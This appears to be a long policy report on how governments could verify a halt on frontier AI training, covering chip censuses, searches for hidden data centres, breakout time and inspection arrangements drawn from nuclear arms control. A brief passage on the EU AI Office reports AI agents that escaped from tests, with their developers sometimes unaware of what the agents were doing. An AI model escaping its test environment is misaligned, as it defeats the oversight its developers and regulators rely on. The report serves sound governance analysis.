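Most small owners have nothing to hide, but they are numerous and may be hard to identify. Inspectors could account for 71% of the stock by dealing with five companies. Outside those five companies, and excluding xAI and CoreWeave as well, other owners hold roughly a quarter of the computing power of all Nvidia chips. Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of who they are. They include dozens of smaller cloud companies, firms such as Tesla, and national AI projects in countries including Canada, France and Singapore. This group probably also includes the holders of smuggled chips.

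Owners also resell chips. A cloud company that replaces its H100s may sell them to a broker, who splits them among twenty buyers in several countries. The original sales ledger is still accurate, but it doesn't show where the chips are now. A registration rule could require sellers to report each transfer, as many countries do for cars, but it would only track chips that someone had already registered.

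An exemption for small owners would make the census cheaper, but it would leave some chips unaccounted for even if nobody cheated. If exempt owners held 2% of a stock of 20 million, that would be 400,000 chips. Inspectors would have to estimate the number with sample surveys, and a cheat could hide chips within the margin of error.

Chip makers could help with the count. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*, Nvidia has drawn up a list of approved customers and sent staff to their data centres at the White House's urging. The American rule of November 2026 introduced licence requirements for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to GZERO Media. Licence applications will record who receives new chips in those countries, but not where the old ones went.

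### South Africa's uranium

Nuclear inspectors have reconstructed an old inventory before. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, using highly enriched uranium from its own pilot plant. It closed the plant in 1990, dismantled the weapons and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it gave a list of all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert such material to weapons. The IAEA then had to establish whether the list was complete.

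The inspectors could measure the uranium that was still there, but they also had to work out how much the plant had ever made. As in the balance for chips, they compared what had gone in, natural uranium, with what had come out, enriched uranium and waste. The figures did not match at first, so the inspectors went back through years of daily operating records to explain the difference. South Africa also let them visit sites that were not on the list and talk to people who had worked there.

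In March 1993, President de Klerk told parliament about the weapons, which the original declaration had not mentioned. South Africa had destroyed many of the design documents by then, but it had kept records of the uranium that went into the weapons and came back out. In September 1993, almost two years after receiving the declaration, the IAEA reported that it had found no indication that the inventory was incomplete, though it did not claim to have proved that nothing was missing.

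South Africa was in many ways an easy case because the government wanted inspectors to believe it, a single plant had made the highly enriched uranium, and the plant's records survived. Chip foundries and packaging plants probably keep records at least as detailed, but a chip census would need records from several companies in rival countries and from thousands of chip owners.

The inspectors in South Africa also had a fixed total to check, because the plant had already closed. The stock of AI chips is still growing. Factories shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, more than twenty times the 1% gap in the example. If a chip census took two years, most of the world's stock would be chips made after the census began. Governments could avoid that by placing inspectors in the packaging plants on the first day to list every new chip before it left, while other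 teams searched for the old ones.

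## How would inspectors find data centres nobody has declared?

Unlike South Africa, Iraq in the 1980s didn't want inspectors to find everything. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and correctly counted the reactor fuel there. But their routine visits didn't cover the secret uranium enrichment programme that Iraq was running at the same time, partly in other buildings at the centre and partly at sites it had never declared, such as Tarmiya.

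Foreign intelligence agencies did only a little better. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. With help from a defector and other governments' satellite images, they found more than twenty sites. In June 1991 one team photographed lorries carrying away parts of enrichment machines while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The machines used a method from the 1940s that Western analysts had thought obsolete, so hardly anyone had been looking for it.

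The IAEA's answer was the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that its board approved in 1997. A country that accepts it has to declare much more, including its uranium mines, its enrichment research and any factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places outside the declared nuclear sites, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs, which can pick up specks of uranium left years earlier. About 140 countries have accepted the protocol, but a country hiding nuclear work can stay out or leave. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021.

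An agreement on AI could copy the wider declarations and the short-notice visits, but it would have no equivalent to the swabs, because training a forbidden model leaves no lasting trace on a chip.

### What it means to find nothing

Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) call computing power detectable and quantifiable in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. This is most true of sites that inspectors already know about. If a reading at such a site looks odd, they can fit a second meter, re-run more outputs or stay for a month. If their tools work, they can become almost certain about that site.

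A search for unknown sites has no such end point. Suppose inspectors think there is a chance h that a country has a hidden cluster, and that a year of searching would find it with probability d. If they find nothing, the chance that it exists is

P = h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h)

If there is initially a 20% chance that a hidden data centre exists, and inspectors would have an 85% chance of finding it within a year, a year without a discovery lowers the chance that it exists to about 4%. If they would have only a 40% chance of finding it, the chance that it exists falls only to 13%. Inspectors can't measure their detection rate directly, because nobody knows how many hidden sites past searches have missed.

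### What each search method can pick up

Most of the methods work better on large sites. At the ratio used earlier, 100,000 H100-equivalents draw about 100 megawatts, as much as 80,000 American homes. A thousand draw about 1 megawatt, and sixteen draw roughly 16 kilowatts, less than many shops.

A 100-megawatt data centre is easy to see from above. It has long halls, a substation, rows of backup generators and many cooling fans, and analysts can estimate its electrical capacity from the number and size of the fans. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so infrared images can help to show whether the building is in use. Public maps of data centres below 100 megawatts are patchy, although there are many such sites and together they could hold a lot of chips. This gap matters because Fithian thinks it took about 100,000 chips to train Astra, which would be near the 100-megawatt limit.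 Intelligence agencies have sharper images and can presumably find smaller sites, but they don't publish how small a site they can detect.

In a country that cooperates, electricity records can reveal smaller data centres. Inspectors could ask for a list of every customer that uses more than, say, 5 megawatts around the clock, and then find out what each one does. But a government that is cheating could leave sites off the list. Inspectors could compare the list with the power lines and substations visible in satellite images, though that would only catch large omissions.

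Construction and purchasing records can expose a site before it has trained anything. A large data centre takes a year or two to build and needs transformers, chillers, generators and network switches, which come from a limited number of manufacturers. It also needs chips, which should show up as missing from the compute accounts. Small sites are harder to find this way because they use ordinary equipment that attracts no attention.

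Network traffic is most revealing when several sites work on one training run, because they have to exchange updates. An internet provider can see how much data passes between two places and when, even if it can't read the data. But video services and office backups also produce heavy, regular traffic, and a cluster that trains on its own needs to send little data out.

Whistleblowers are the main exception to the rule that small sites are harder to find, because a technician can report a small site as easily as a large one. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group publicly revealed Iran's undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. MIRI's draft agreement offers rewards and safe harbour to people who report secret AI projects. It is hard to predict how many would come forward, especially in a country where an informant's family would stay behind.

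Intelligence agencies can combine all of these clues with intercepted messages and reports from their own informants. But they may not tell the inspectors promptly, because disclosing a discovery can reveal how they made it. The United States, Britain and France had watched another Iranian enrichment plant, at Fordow, for years before they announced it in September 2009.

A challenge inspection can settle a suspicion about a site, but someone must suspect the site first. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed such inspections since 1997, and a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it. No member is known to have requested one. A government that makes a mistaken accusation is embarrassed and may face an inspection in return, and even a correct accusation may expose its source. MIRI would also allow random inspections,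 which don't require an accusation but find little. If 10 of a country's 20,000 large industrial buildings held hidden clusters, 200 random visits would have only about a 10% chance of reaching any of them.

### False alarms

False-alarm rates matter a lot in this kind of search because hidden sites are rare, but published figures are hard to find. If 10 of those 20,000 buildings hide clusters, a method that flags 80% of the hidden clusters and 1% of the other buildings would find 8 real sites and raise about 200 false alarms. A flagged building would then have about a 4% chance of being a secret data centre. Few governments would open a factory to foreign inspectors on that evidence.

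A second method with the same error rates would leave about 6 real sites and 2 false alarms, provided that it makes different mistakes. Two kinds of satellite image may both mistake a cold store for a data centre, whereas a satellite image and a purchasing record probably won't. This is the best argument for running several searches at once. It also raises the chance of finding a site in the first place. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

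d = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)…

Five methods that each had a 32% chance of finding a site would together have an 85% chance. The weakest-link rule still applies to the choice between ways of cheating, but searching for the same site in several ways raises the chance of finding it. Analysts would have to decide whether to act on one alarm or wait for two, and waiting for two would lose some of that gain.

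### How much could a government hide?

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario behind Plan A, gives the most detailed public estimates. In it, the United States and China reach their deal in 2029.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a fictional scenario in which companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents are the first to declare their holdings. Within a year, the two governments account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. About 1% of sales still can't be traced to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no records of their customers or because owners have retired the chips. Analysts later find half of that 1% with satellite images. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward. Because these events are fictional, they aren't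 evidence of how well satellites work.

The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could hold back between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the American government carries out its side competently and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write the scenario, puts the tracked share at 98.5%, which leaves 1.5% hidden. Hamamoto points out that this number is Alexander's, and that in the scenario's main text each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

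The scenario's world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so even these small shares amount to a lot of computing power. The last column assumes that the hidden chips work together at 40% of their peak speed.

| Estimate | Hidden share | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement, low end | 0.1% | 200,000 | 145 days |
| Covert project in one branch of the story | 0.25% | 500,000 | 58 days |
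| Main text, after a year of checks | About 1% | 2 million | 2 weeks |
| Supplement, high end | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 10 days |

According to Alexander, the team calculates that a country hiding 1.5% would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) and gain a decisive advantage from it. The team reasons that progress depends heavily on computing power, and that the rest of the world would be using around 100 million chips for AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project's 500,000.

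The authors also think that somebody would very likely discover a project of that size. They are less sure without new tools such as reliable lie detectors, which they expect to exist by 2040. Such tools would not help in the first years of a halt that began now.

### Objections to the estimates

Plan A's estimate of a decade depends on what the rest of the world is doing. Under Plan A, legal training resumes in 2030 and uses ever larger clusters, so a hidden project falls further behind each year. Under a long training halt, the legal frontier stands still, and a covert project only has to beat models that already exist. With 500,000 chips, it could repeat a run the size of Astra's in about a month. The estimate is therefore much less reassuring for a ten-year halt than for Plan A.

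A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that someone might discover a learning algorithm so efficient that it needs only modest hardware, in which case restrictions on giant data centres wouldn't help. The reader wanted to restrict who may learn about advanced AI research, much as governments restrict nuclear secrets. One reply was that the criticism is overstated, since Plan A is also meant to slow progress in algorithms. Another was that secrecy wouldn't stop the most likely cheats, because if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the discovery and either could use it in secret.

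Plan A has a further weakness here because it makes nearly all AI research public, so a covert project can read it too. As Hamamoto describes it, the plan would address this by steering progress towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms. Progress would then depend more on data centres, which a government can switch off, than on algorithms, which it can't recall.

Today's chip trade suggests that a hidden share of 1% may be optimistic. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips alone make up about 3% of the world's stock. The comparison is imperfect because China could still declare those chips, but the United States lost track of them despite having strong reasons to stop the trade.

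The supplement assumes that diversion begins a year before the deal. Governments would discuss a treaty publicly for months, so anyone who planned to cheat could start during the talks. American and Chinese officials could reduce this risk by collecting sales records before they agree on anything else.

### Would many small sites escape notice?

A violator might spread one training run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. MIRI's draft agreement already forbade this, since it treated chips networked to work together as one cluster. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the rule was hard to enforce. If every site stayed below the registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, an owner whose site was discovered could deny that it was part of a larger cluster.

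To see how serious the problem was, the post's author built a simulator that starts from published training experiments and extrapolates to networks larger than anyone has tried. MIRI then added a memory limit to the threshold, so a cluster now also has to be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. According to the simulator, the added limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and forces the violator to use five times as many sites.

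MIRI argues that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. The initial round-up of chips would leave few to build it with. It would need tens of thousands of sites, and any of the technicians who visited them might report it. Inspectors at one site might also find evidence linking it to the others.

The argument about technicians can be put in numbers. If each of n sites has a chance r of giving the operation away in a year, and the sites are independent, then

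d = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With 20,000 sites, the chance of discovery is 86% if r is 0.01% and 18% if r is 0.001%. Nobody has measured r, and it would surely vary between countries. The sites also wouldn't be independent, because a government that frightens one technician into silence probably frightens most of the others.

MIRI's case is strongest for training runs at the frontier. Its draft agreement also bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a violator could exceed that limit with far fewer sites. If 100 were enough, the same 0.01% chance of discovery at each would expose the operation only about 1% of the time. With today's methods, a run of that size would produce nothing like Astra, but it would still break the agreement. More efficient algorithms would also make runs of that size more worrying each year.

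Other evidence also counts against MIRI's position. Low-communication training methods have made slow internet connections less of a barrier, and investigators have often learned of chip smuggling only after the chips had gone. However, a secret training network gives people many more chances to notice it than smuggling does, because thousands of machines have to keep running for months after the chips are delivered.

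The simulator's results are also hard for outsiders to judge, because the post summarises a research report that had not been published as of April 2026. The extrapolation from small experiments could be wrong in either direction. If large networks are less efficient than those experiments suggest, for example, a violator would need even more sites.

### Breakout time

How good a search has to be depends on how fast a violator could move. Arms-control negotiators call this breakout time. In the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, it meant the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials put it at two to three months before the deal. The deal's limits on Iran's centrifuges and uranium stockpile were meant to stretch it to at least a year, to give other governments time to notice and respond.

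For a training halt, breakout time runs from the decision to cheat until a covert project reaches a dangerous capability. Detection has to come earlier than that by a margin long enough to confirm the finding and stop the run:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Suppose a covert run takes 12 months. Inspectors have either a 40% or an 85% chance of finding it in a year, spread evenly over time. If they need t months to respond, they have to find the run within the first 12 − t months, and the chance of that is

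P = 1 − (1 − d)^((12 − t)/12)

| Time needed to respond | Chance of stopping the run if d = 40% | Chance of stopping the run if d = 85% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 85% |
| 3 months | 32% | 76% |
| 6 months | 23% | 61% |

With the weaker search, the violator would probably finish training before anyone noticed. That search would take 16 months to find half of such runs, compared with about four and a half months for the stronger, 85% search. If governments take six months to respond, even the stronger search stops only three runs in five.

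A longer breakout time helps both searches. If the run took 24 months and the response took three months, the two searches would have a 59% and a 96% chance of stopping it. Halving the number of chips roughly doubles the length of the run, which is a strong reason to keep hidden clusters small even when inspectors can't eliminate them. Building a new site also gives inspectors more time, and the construction may be the easiest part to see, but they get no such warning if the violator already has a finished building.

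Breakout time is much harder to estimate for AI than for uranium. Engineers can work out how fast a centrifuge enriches uranium, but nobody knows exactly how much more training would turn a permitted model into a dangerous one. Permitted models also help with the research, so a halt at a higher capability level leaves less work to do and better tools for doing it. Negotiators might reasonably aim for an estimated breakout time of two or three years, hoping that the true figure is at least one.

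If the halt starts because a model has crossed the trigger, the company that made the model already has the dangerous capability, so its breakout time to that level is zero. For that company, inspectors would be guarding against its reaching the next level of capability, and against theft or misuse of the model it has.

### How much searching does a single-developer halt need?

To verify a halt at one company, inspectors can start with the company and follow its connections outwards, without surveying the world's industrial buildings. The company can use a hidden cluster only if somebody pays for it, some of the company's engineers work on it, and the company's code or model weights get there. All three leave evidence at a place the inspectors already know about.

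Payments are probably the most useful evidence of a large undeclared site. Renting 100,000 H100-equivalents at $2 per chip-hour costs about $146 million a month, which an auditor with access to the bank accounts should find without satellite imagery. Renting 1,000 costs about $1.5 million a month, which could pass for an ordinary bill. To find a cluster that small, inspectors would rely more on the confidential channel for engineers.

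Satellite images, power records and purchasing records would still be useful, mostly for following up leads. If an employee mentioned a data centre in another state, a domestic regulator could look up who owned it, how much power it drew and who had supplied the chips. It could also get a warrant to enter the site. The regulator would know in advance that most other large data centres were irrelevant, so it would face far fewer false alarms.

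The search becomes much harder if a government lends the company a secret cluster. The payments may then never pass through the company's accounts, and the owner of the building won't answer questions. The inspectors could still watch the engineers and the weights, which they couldn't do for a project they had never heard of. But to find the building, they would need the same satellites, informants and intelligence agencies as in a worldwide search.

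## Should domestic regulators or international inspectors do the checking?

A domestic regulator can force a company to open its records, but a rival government may not believe the regulator's findings. Other governments would find international inspectors more convincing. However, the inspectors would depend on the host government for access, and the company would want to show them as little as possible.

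| | Domestic regulator | International inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Can compel records and testimony and punish false statements, if the legislature has given it those powers | Only the access that the agreement grants, which the host government has to enforce |
| Access to secrets | Can be broad, since the secrets stay in the country | Narrow, since an inspector may work for a rival |
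| Technical staff | Competes with AI companies for the same engineers | Can borrow experts from many countries, but the host may reject some of them |
| Speed | Hours, with a warrant and political backing | Usually at least the agreed notice period |
| Independence | Usually independent of the company, less so of its own government | Independent of the host, but member states may apply pressure |
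| Credibility abroad | Low among rivals | Higher, especially if rivals take part |

Either a domestic regulator or an international agency could run short of staff. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that an inspector may have to watch whenever a technician opens a sealed rack to replace a chip. If 5% of the chips in a cluster of 100,000 failed each year, technicians would replace about 14 a day. A regulator could station its own staff at the site, while an international agency would have to get visas and security clearances for its staff at every large site.

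### What regulators could demand in December 2026

The table describes a regulator with all the powers it needs, but no government appears to have created one yet. The European Commission comes closest. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers must also keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content (Legal 500, 2026, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*). The AI Act, which grants the Commission these powers, requires providers to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The Commission can also fine providers that answer its information requests falsely or incompletely.

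The Commission has moved slowly so far. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In early November it was still analysing the answers and had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that she had learned of some incidents from the press and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). In the 11 weeks after the first requests, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could have performed about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The office might act faster on a suspected breach of a halt than it did on these questions about safety practices, but it hasn't yet shown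 that it can.

The law's scope is a bigger obstacle. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt the Act covers the summer's incidents, though a Commission official argues that it can apply when an escaped model affects the European market. A hidden training run would have no such effect until the developer released the model. The Commission could perhaps confirm that a model already on sale in Europe had not changed, but it probably couldn't demand job records from a cluster in Texas, so it could not confirm that training had stopped.

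California's main law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety plan, report serious incidents to the state, and make no false statements about whether they are following the plan. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A second law makes developers publish summaries of their training data, but only when they release a model. Neither law gives an official the right to read job logs or enter a data centre, so California could not confirm a halt either. SB 53 could still help in one case, where a developer's plan promised to stop training at some level of capability and the developer falsely claimed to have stopped. That claim would break state law, and an employee who reported it would have some protection.

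Illinois SB 315 concerns independent audits of large developers. An audit could confirm a halt only if it covered the job records of every cluster and took place while the halt was in force. A yearly review of whether a company follows its own safety policies would come too late and cover the wrong records.

The states' powers may also shrink. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Payne 2025, *White House Executive Order*). The order also calls for federal legislation to override many of these laws, except those on "AI compute and data center infrastructure". A state could argue that inspecting data centres falls within the exception, but nobody has tested that argument.

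### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with four layers of checks. Each company puts controls on its models during training and use, has an internal team test the controls, brings in an outside auditor, and appoints an independent board committee to receive the reports. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. The accord also leaves the companies to work out the auditing standards, and Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that the government appoints no common auditor.

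At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies set some dates, which the White House announced (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*):

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" for the board committee to have met to review its compliance.

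Meeting these dates would not let an official confirm that training had stopped. The auditors will check whether a company's controls on its models work, and they will report to its board. But they should at least know about major training runs, because the controls have to cover models in training. Without new legislation, the companies could sign contracts that require the auditors, during a halt, to send a named official a list of every job still running. The official could not punish anyone for a false list, though, unless some other law applied.

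Two other federal initiatives don't seem to involve inspecting data centres. An order in June created a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy and report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027 (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). The signatories did concede that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

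### Who would inspect under an international agreement?

Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which a foreign state or an international agency examines a company's activities itself, from indirect verification, in which it examines the work of the company's national regulator. The state doing the checking will usually prefer direct verification because the information is more reliable, while the state under inspection will usually prefer indirect verification because it can keep its secrets within the country. Harack and colleagues take no position on which is better.

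In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency that would start with indirect checks and add direct ones later. National regulators would first require companies to announce large training runs, report how they use their data centres and accept audits. The agency would set common standards and compare what companies publish with independent findings. Later it would test remote cryptographic checks, and only then try inspections. Its inspectors would visit the largest clusters and examine randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. A country that refused to take part could not import the most advanced chips.

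Belfield designed the agency to make frontier development safer, so it would need a different mandate to enforce a halt. It would also take years or decades to build. The IAEA, which it is modeled on, began work in 1957 but didn't agree on its standard inspection terms until the early 1970s. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, partly because its members would worry about Chinese espionage. Such an agency could check a halt at an American company on behalf of Britain or Japan, but it couldn't verify a worldwide halt.

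Rival states can also inspect each other without an agency. The 1987 INF treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Under it, each side kept up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years to check what came out. Neither had to trust a third party, and each knew that if it obstructed the other's inspectors, its own would probably be obstructed too. Inspectors could similarly watch a data centre's gate for chips, but they would have to look inside to see what the chips were doing. Other countries would also have to rely on whatever the two rivals chose to tell them.

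A third design leaves inspection to national regulators and has others check their work. International aviation uses something like this, and in finance, governments send experts to evaluate one another's controls on money laundering. These reviews are years apart. That may be often enough to judge whether a country's rules are sound, but a forbidden training run could finish between two reviews.

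Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that verification still requires the parties to trust the first declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Friedman adds that China is good at directing its companies but poorly suited to independent auditing and truthful disclosure of military-linked work, while the United States has the auditors and courts but much less ability to direct companies quickly. If that's right, indirect verification would work badly between the two, because Washington would have to rely on a Chinese regulator for that auditing and disclosure. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse.

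### Neighbours who inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil combine all these arrangements. Both had secret nuclear programmes under military governments, and each worried about the other's. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, to account for their nuclear material.

Nuclear plant operators in Brazil and Argentina report to their own national authority, which reports to ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency. ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, most of them on loan from national nuclear organisations. The IAEA also inspects the plants, under an agreement with both countries and ABACC. It often shares visits and equipment with ABACC but draws its own conclusions. A country that filed a false report would therefore have to deceive both inspectors from a neighbour with good reasons to be suspicious and an agency that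 answers to neither government.

Even so, the IAEA and Brazil had a serious dispute over secrecy. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its new Resende enrichment plant and refused to let inspectors see behind them, saying it had to protect the design. After months of argument, they agreed that inspectors could examine the pipes and valves and check the uranium going in and coming out, while most of the machinery stayed hidden.

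ABACC had advantages that a Chinese-American agency would lack. Brazil and Argentina had few plants, and their relations were already improving. Their presidents had visited each other's secret enrichment plants in the late 1980s, before the agency existed. The layers of inspection may have worked well partly because the two countries had already decided to trust each other.

### Three inspections or seven

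In the 1963 test-ban talks, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. War on the Rocks points out that neither number came from a technical calculation. Each was a government's judgement about how much doubt to accept.

A made-up example shows why a calculation would not have settled the matter. Suppose seismographs picked up 50 unexplained tremors a year, five of which were secret tests. Inspecting three tremors at random would give a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and inspecting seven would give a 55% chance. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors. A government that wanted the treaty could argue that a 28% risk of exposure was enough to deter cheating, while an opponent could argue that even 55% was too low to rely on for the country's security.

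Opponents of the ban also had a real technical argument, because setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity weakens the tremor. They could assume that the Soviet Union would find a suitable site, dig the cavity unnoticed and leave no other trace. Supporters could reply that all this would be very difficult. The science limited what either side could plausibly claim, but it could not settle how much risk to accept.

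An article in War on the Rocks predicts that AI verification will set off a cycle of such disputes. A country that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, and the stricter checks increase the fear of espionage. Better analysis can speed up the cycle, because software that detects forbidden training in a cluster's records might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. An inspected government also has to consider what future software might find in the records that inspectors keep.

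The problem is worst when permitted and forbidden work look alike and happen in the same place. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. War on the Rocks draws on their comparison of missile silos, which are easy to recognise from a distance, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon. A data centre is as easy to spot as a silo, but what its chips are doing is as hard to see as what is in the fermenter.

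### How inspectors could learn less

A training halt may suffer less from this conflict than other AI agreements. The War on the Rocks article uses the example of a treaty under which both countries keep training and monitor each other's large runs. Inspectors would then be close to the methods behind each country's next model. Under a halt, nobody should be using those methods on the declared clusters. Inspectors might still learn how a company serves its customers and how much spare capacity it has, but those secrets are usually less valuable.

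Governments can also use managed access to limit what inspectors see, as Brazil did at Resende. Inspectors could count the racks, check that the fast cables are missing and attach their own power meter, without opening a server or reading a log. This works well for a cluster that is switched off or split into small pieces, but not for one that still runs a mix of jobs.

For such clusters, the two sides might use equipment that both have inspected. Harack and colleagues propose a verification data centre in a neutral country, which both sides would monitor. The inspectors' tests would run on the same machines that hold the company's records, and each side could read the other's testing code before it ran. Only a result of "compliant" or "not compliant" would leave the building for each test. They say building could start now, but the builders would face security problems that have no publicly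 known solution. The two sides may also find it easier to agree on separate monitoring devices made from old, simple chips than on features inside the newest chips, because checking those features would mean inspecting the chipmakers' most valuable secrets.

Automated auditors would do much of the testing there. Their memory can be erased afterwards, unlike a human inspector's. But Harack and colleagues think the inspecting state would trust software somewhat less than a person, and a program may also miss a trick it wasn't designed to look for. METR and Redwood had the same worry about the AI agents that read OpenAI's logs for them. Harack and colleagues would therefore keep human assessors for disputed cases. The assessors might have to agree not to work for any government or major AI company for some years afterwards. In the most extreme version, they would live in isolation, which Harack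 and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

Even yes-or-no answers reveal information when there are many of them. If the equipment sent a daily answer for each of 1,000 racks, a year of missing answers would show how often the racks broke down. A single weekly answer for the whole site would reveal much less, but a violation could then go unnoticed for up to a week.

War on the Rocks suggests that a jointly trusted panel should test the equipment before negotiators take fixed positions, and publish what the equipment can detect and how much sensitive information it leaks. An international group of scientists did similar work before the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, spending two decades testing ideas that later went into its verification system. AI negotiators don't have that long, and no panel can decide how much risk a government should accept. But the tests could stop opponents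 from raising the same technical doubt every time an agreement is close.

### Which verifier suits which halt?

A domestic regulator is the better choice when a single developer halts training and only its own government needs to confirm it. With the right powers it can act quickly, and the company's secrets stay in the country. The United States would need a new law for this. The law could copy the Commission's power to fine a company for false answers, add a right to enter data centres, and cover unreleased models.

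If foreign governments also want proof, the domestic regulator should still do most of the checking, because nobody else can force the company to answer. Foreign or international inspectors could then repeat some of the checks. Suppose the regulator certifies that 40 clusters have stopped training, and foreign inspectors check eight at random. If five certificates are false, the inspectors have a 69% chance of picking at least one of those clusters. If only one is false, the chance is 20%. The inspectors should therefore visit all the largest clusters and sample the rest, choosing the sample themselves at short notice.

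The inspectors would also need to install their own meters, since rechecking the regulator's readings would add little. None of this would replace the search for a cluster that the government had secretly lent to the company. Washington might accept foreign inspectors only if Beijing allowed the same at a Chinese developer. The two governments would then be inspecting each other on a small scale.

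A worldwide halt needs direct inspection, at least between the United States and China, because neither is likely to rely solely on the other's regulator. An arrangement like ABACC's seems the most promising. National regulators would collect the records, American and Chinese inspectors would check each other's sites, and an international agency would draw its own conclusions on behalf of other countries. For countries with few AI chips, occasional reviews of their regulators could be enough, provided someone tracked new chips arriving.

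The full version would not be ready for a halt that began this winter. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody can yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious work would make it possible. Until then, the two governments could send each other small teams to confirm that the largest clusters were switched off. These inspections would reveal very little about how either country trains its models.

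## How much more work is a worldwide halt to verify?

Verifying a worldwide halt would probably take 40 to 50 times as much staff and money as verifying a halt at one large developer. This ratio is rough because nobody has run either kind of inspection. It also excludes the value that owners would lose while their chips sit idle, which may be the largest cost of a worldwide halt.

The table assumes a developer with 2.5 million H100-equivalents (about twice what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025), a world stock of 50 million, and a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP on training runs. Sourced entries are published figures, and the text below the table explains the assumptions behind the estimated ones.

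| | Single-developer halt | Worldwide halt |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | 2.5 million H100-equivalents (estimated) | 50 million (estimated) |
| Sites | 30 (estimated) | 1,750 with at least 1,000 H100-equivalents each (estimated) |
| Operators | The developer and about five providers (estimated) | Five owners with 71% of the stock (sourced); hundreds of others (estimated) |
| Jurisdictions | One to three (estimated) | About 40 (estimated) |
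| Inspectors and auditors | About 60 (estimated) | About 1,700 (estimated) |
| Running cost | $31 million a year (estimated) | $1.6 billion a year (estimated) |
| Initial equipment | Up to $125 million (estimated) | Single-digit billions of dollars (sourced) |
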